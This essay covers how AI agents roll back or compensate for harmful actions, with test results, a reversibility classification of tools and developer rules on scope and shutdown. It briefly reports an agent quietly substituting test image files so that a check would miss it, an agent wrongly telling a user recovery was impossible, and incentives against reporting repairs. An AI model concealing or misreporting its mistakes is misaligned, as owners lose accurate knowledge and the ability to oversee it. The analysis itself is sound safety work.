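After a mistake, a system may have to restore both the agent's record of events and the world outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always cut the agent's record back to an earlier point, but can restore the world only partly, depending on what the agent did. Some actions, such as renaming a file, have an exact inverse. Others have only a compensation, which is a further action that leaves things in an acceptable state, such as a refund, and some actions have neither an inverse nor a compensation.

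One way to undo actions is to save snapshots. AgentRewind, the system that Zhuang and colleagues built, saves the agent's record and the files in its workspace each time the agent's language model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier snapshot and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the record and files, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, all of which an agent could also solve without going back. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, met all of a task's requirements.

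| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and record, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Record and note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not the record | 65.9% |
| Files and record, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's record without the files was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the record then no longer matched the files. Leaving out the note was also worse than restoring nothing, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that without it the agent may repeat its mistakes.

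In another test, the agent continued 50 runs that had already failed, starting from the same point with and without AgentRewind. It recovered 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without. These are large gains, but the tests measured whether the agent finished tasks, not whether it harmed other people. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a message to another service.

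The other main technique is to pair each action with one that reverses it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides its work into limited steps, keeps a stack of completed actions, and uses a severity measure to decide whether to keep or undo each step.

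Suppose an agent creates an account for a new employee, gives the account access to the payroll, and emails the password to the wrong person. The agent then works backwards through these steps. It can't recall the email, so it compensates by changing the password, then withdraws the access and deletes the account. If the recipient has already logged in and read the payroll, none of these actions can undo that disclosure.

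This is why some systems check whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it. *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed one, and refuses the action if the result falls below a threshold. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember their past work, explains why the timing matters. If a system hasn't recorded which effects followed from a decision, it lacks the information to undo them when the decision turns out to be wrong. The survey found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing external effects such as payments was rarer still.

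### Which repairs need permission

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn these distinctions into rules about when an agent needs permission. They sorted 536 tools, which agents use to operate other software, into five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Share of tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 62.1% | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
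| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | 21.5% | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if the system has saved the full earlier state, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Few tools meet all three conditions. Even the 5.8% may be too high, because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed, also with AI assistance, a sample that included all 31 tools labelled restorable, and he rated only two tools in the sample as restorable.

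A repair is an action too, so the same rules can apply to it. If an agent has a saved copy of a file that nobody else has worked on, it can keep the damaged version, restore the saved copy and tell the owner. The repair is riskier if other people have been working on the file.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent edit a text file and then undoing the edit in three ways. In some runs, somebody else changed the file in between. They repeated each case with four versions of the text and got the same result every time.

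| Change after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore it only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A different paragraph | Later work lost | File left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| The same line | Later work lost | File left for a person to decide | File left for a person to decide |

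Restoring the whole file has the same fault as the starting-state baseline, because it reverses everyone's changes. Merging is closer to the initial inaction baseline, because it is meant to produce the file that would exist if the agent had done nothing. When the agent and another person have edited the same line, it is unclear what that person would have written without the agent, so the merge stops and leaves the decision to a person.

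An undo command can reverse the wrong change. In another test, the agent saved a version of a project in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and then a colleague saved another. The standard command to go back one version removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed that row, but a check that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a perfect repair because the two matched exactly.

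These were small tests designed to find such failures, so they don't show how often undoing fails in practice. Still, they give an agent good reason to check for other people's changes before it restores anything.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* deals with repair mostly through what the agent does beforehand. The assistant should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer actions it can easily reverse itself. Before an irreversible step, it may need to back up the current state or do a trial run. It should also document what it has done and explain how to reverse it. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead.

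The document also requires the user and the assistant to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must ask. The assistant may not go outside this scope even when this seems to be in the user's interest. A coding agent with permission to edit a program can therefore correct its own faulty edit, but if that edit has damaged a database outside its scope, it must tell the user and ask before repairing it.

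This is a sensible rule for a case like PocketOS. It works less well when harm is spreading and the owner is asleep, because the agent may not be allowed to limit the damage. The owner can avoid this by approving emergency measures in advance. The shopkeeper, for instance, could let the agent close the checkout but not change any prices.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the new version, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that followed this would not have told Lemkin flatly that recovery was impossible. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model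 Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026. The code concentrates on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under that rule, an agent that met mismatched credentials and had no permission to replace them would have to leave its task unfinished. OpenAI's rule about scope has the same result, except that the agent must also ask for a wider scope.

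### Repairs that nobody hears about

An agent that repairs its mistake without telling the owner may leave her less informed than if it hadn't repaired the damage. Suppose it overwrites a file and restores an exact copy a second later. The owner has lost nothing, but she doesn't know that the agent makes this kind of mistake, and next time there may be no copy to restore.

Failing to report a repair is worse when the repair is imperfect. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to preserve six deliberately faulty image files, which engineers used to check that a program rejected bad images. Without AgentRewind, the agent ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files with valid images. It then made new faulty files. Their contents didn't match the originals, but the program still rejected them, so a test that checked only for rejection would have missed the substitution.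 With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before the mistake and recovered the original files.

A side-effect penalty doesn't encourage the agent to report such a repair, and may discourage reporting. If the agent had never acted, the owner would have no mistake to know about. Her knowledge of the mistake is therefore a deviation from the initial inaction baseline, and a sufficiently detailed measure would penalize the agent for telling her.

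The duty to tell the owner has to be a separate norm that applies whether or not the repair succeeds, because in the chain "don't break it ⊗ repair it ⊗ tell the owner" it applies only if the repair fails. For a small correction, a line in a log that the owner can read later may be enough. The designer should keep that log where a rollback won't change it. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback also reverses the AI's conversation history, so an owner who used it to recover her data could lose the agent's account of what it had done.
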